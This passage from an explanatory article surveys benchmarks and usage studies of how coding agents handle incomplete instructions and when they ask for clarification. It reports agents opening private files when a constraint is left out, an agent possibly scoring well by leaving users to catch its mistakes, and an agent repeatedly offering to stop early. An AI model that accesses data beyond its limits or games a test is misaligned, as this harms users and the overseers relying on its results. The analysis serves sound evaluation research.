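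The researchers then added another tool for asking and detailed advice on when to use it. The best version of the advice raised Codex's success rate to 53 percent, but Claude Code's only to 15 percent. Telling Codex that it must ask or it would fail raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. A low score can therefore reflect the product's instructions as much as the model's judgment.

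*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, tests every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, and each combination attempts every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. An agent completes a task if it produces the required result by the required steps. It succeeds only if it also obeys every constraint in the complete version, including any it was never told.

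| Instructions | Completed | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

"Context" here means information such as which data source to use. Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when a constraint was missing, which fits the earlier point that instructions that lack a needed constraint can look complete.

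But the zero in the last row exaggerates the problem. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent from opening certain private files. The version with the missing constraint removes this rule and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. Its tool descriptions also omit the warning that the files are private. An agent that follows these instructions and opens the files still fails.

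Results with complete instructions did not predict results with incomplete ones well. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the five models with complete instructions but came fourth on average across the incomplete versions. The best harness also depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

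Agents in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. Nobody answered these requests, so an agent that stopped to wait for an answer failed the task. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This moved NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one request would restore all the missing information and ignores any violation before the request.

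### When the agent is told that the user is busy

Agents in *LHAW* could ask a simulated user questions. On the short tasks with software tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved 32 percentage points more of the tasks when they could ask, but Claude needed fewer than half as many questions. *LHAW* defines "gain per question" as the improvement divided by the number of questions.

They then tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would adjust to a user's circumstances. They added a note to its instructions saying that the user was waiting to answer, was working but available, or was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The table shows the results of 300 runs for each version. Progress is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

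| What the note told the agent | Questions asked | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |

When told in a note that the user was busy, the agent asked a third fewer questions than it did without a note, but it also lost more than a quarter of the benefit of asking. The 62 questions it dropped had been worth about 0.11 points each, not much less than the average of 0.13 without a note. The agent still showed some judgment, asking about one question per run in outcome-critical tasks when the user was waiting, and about one in every five runs in benign tasks when the user was busy.

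The gain per question is 0.13 both with no note and with a busy user, so it can't show which behaviour is better. Subtracting a question cost can. Suppose that completing a whole task is worth 1 and each question costs $k$. The average value of asking per run is then

$$0.233 - \frac{186}{300}k \quad \text{with no note}, \qquad 0.167 - \frac{124}{300}k \quad \text{for a busy user}$$

When all four versions are compared, the note about a waiting user gives the best result if $k$ is below about 0.09, no note is best between 0.09 and 0.32, and the note about a busy user is best between 0.32 and 0.40. Above 0.40, the agent should not ask at all. A designer should therefore tell this agent that the user is busy only if the burden of a question is about a third of the value of the whole task. These thresholds come from one model and one set of tasks, and *LHAW* does not itself assign a value to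 $k$.

### What the scores miss

Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight. Suppose the request for the quarterly report has four gaps. Resolving the meaning of "quarter" is worth 4, as before, while resolving the title, font and page size is worth 0.1 each. An agent that asks only about the quarter has an Ask-F1 of 0.40. An agent that asks only about the other three has an Ask-F1 of 0.86, although its report may cover the wrong three months. After subtracting 0.5 for each question, the first agent's net value is 3.5 and the second's is −1.2.

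This matters less in HiL-Bench, which includes only gaps that prevent a correct solution. But an agent that fills three of four gaps still usually fails, so Ask-F1 gives credit for partial progress that may be useless to the user.

Scoring agents by total reward minus a penalty for asking questions avoids both problems, but someone has to set the penalty, and changing it can change how the agents rank, as it did in the tests by Dong and colleagues. A tester could report results for several penalties. Ask-F1 doesn't need a penalty, and it helps explain why an agent failed, since low recall and low precision need different remedies.

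A lucky guess can also pass. HiL-Bench limits this by using gaps that are hard to guess, but counting the best of three runs makes luck more of a problem in other tests. Suppose the manager means the fiscal quarter, and an agent picks that reading at random in 60 percent of runs. The chance that it is right at least once in three runs is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94 percent, but the chance that it is right all three times is only about 22 percent. A real manager usually sees just one report, which has a 60 percent chance of using the right quarter.

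*AM-Bench* reports how often a model succeeds in at least one of three runs and how often it succeeds in all three. On the incomplete versions of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in 39.9 percent of cases, the best result of any model, but in all three runs in only 11.0 percent. GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in 36.1 percent and in all three runs in 12.3 percent.

### Simulated users

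In HiL-Bench, a language model plays the person who answers the agent's questions, and it labels a question irrelevant if it doesn't address a known gap. This makes the test easy to repeat but gives the agent unusual help. The simulated person is always available, never gets tired or makes an honest mistake, and its replies in effect show the agent whether it has found a gap.

Newer benchmarks make the conversation more realistic in different ways:

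- In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent questions a simulated client before it builds a piece of software. A second model checks that each reply is accurate and answers only what the agent asked. The benchmark tests separately what the agent learned about the requirements and whether its software works, so a tester can tell poor questioning from poor programming.
- In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user inspects the agent's work and sends corrections, with an average of about seven messages per run. This tests whether an agent can learn from feedback it did not request.
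- *UserSWE* (2026) bases its simulated users on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. The opening messages and the way one turn leads to the next follow patterns in the real sessions. The benchmark has only 72 tasks, because it repeats its software tests after every turn.

None of these features makes the user's time scarce. In one of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT*, the simulated user sent 27 messages and used tools 332 times to examine the agent's work. Few real users would be that patient, so an agent could do well in this test by leaving the user to find its mistakes.

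A tester can avoid simulating a person if the source is a collection of documents. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey of machine learning research and has it search for the rest of the text. Each search returns the passages close enough in meaning to the query. Because the researchers have the complete document, they can calculate exactly how much the agent missed. The best agents found 42.5 percent of the passages from Wikipedia and 29.2 percent of those from the surveys.

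Kim and colleagues also have the agent estimate what share of the passages it has found. This tests how well the agent can estimate what it is still missing, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure. The models' estimates had consistent biases, but the researchers corrected for these with a margin of error calculated from other examples. The corrected ranges contained the true share about 90 percent of the time, as intended.

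### Deployed agents

Researchers can also study records of real use instead of simulating users. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that the difference was larger on more complex tasks.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents asked much less often. Their dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions, spanning eight months up to September 2026, from software developers who agreed to publish their records. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response to it. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. After about 46 percent of turns, they corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure.

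The two studies' results may differ partly because they cover different users and periods. The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to install a recording tool, so they may not be typical. Anthropic's data covers a much wider group of users, but only for its own product, and Claude itself classified the reasons for each stop.

A rate of 3 percent of turns is also hard to compare with benchmark results, because benchmarks usually count questions per task and choose tasks in which something is missing. The average session in SWE-chat has about 13 user messages, so 3 percent of turns is roughly two questions in every five sessions. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, and many of these small requests probably needed no clarification.

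Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance, which leaves users to correct them. The data are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because they show that a user objected but not whether a question would have prevented the mistake. Asking might have helped if the agent misread the request, but not if it understood the request and wrote faulty code, since the user then had no missing information to give. The data also don't show how often the agent was right not to ask.

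Some users may also prefer to correct an agent rather than answer its questions, and a question is less useful when a correction takes little effort. Tang and colleagues, in a study cited by *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), examined 11,579 sessions with coding assistants and found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as the work progressed.

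Even counting what users and agents wrote can be difficult. *RealSWE* (2026) examined the first request in each session of an earlier version of SWE-chat and found that more than half of the text recorded as coming from users was written by agents or inserted by software tools.

An agent may ask a question to offer to stop working rather than to get information. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person worked with Claude Code to make programs run faster. The agent asked 35 multiple-choice questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current result. Counting all 35 as attempts to learn what the person wanted could be misleading, because many may have been offers to finish early.
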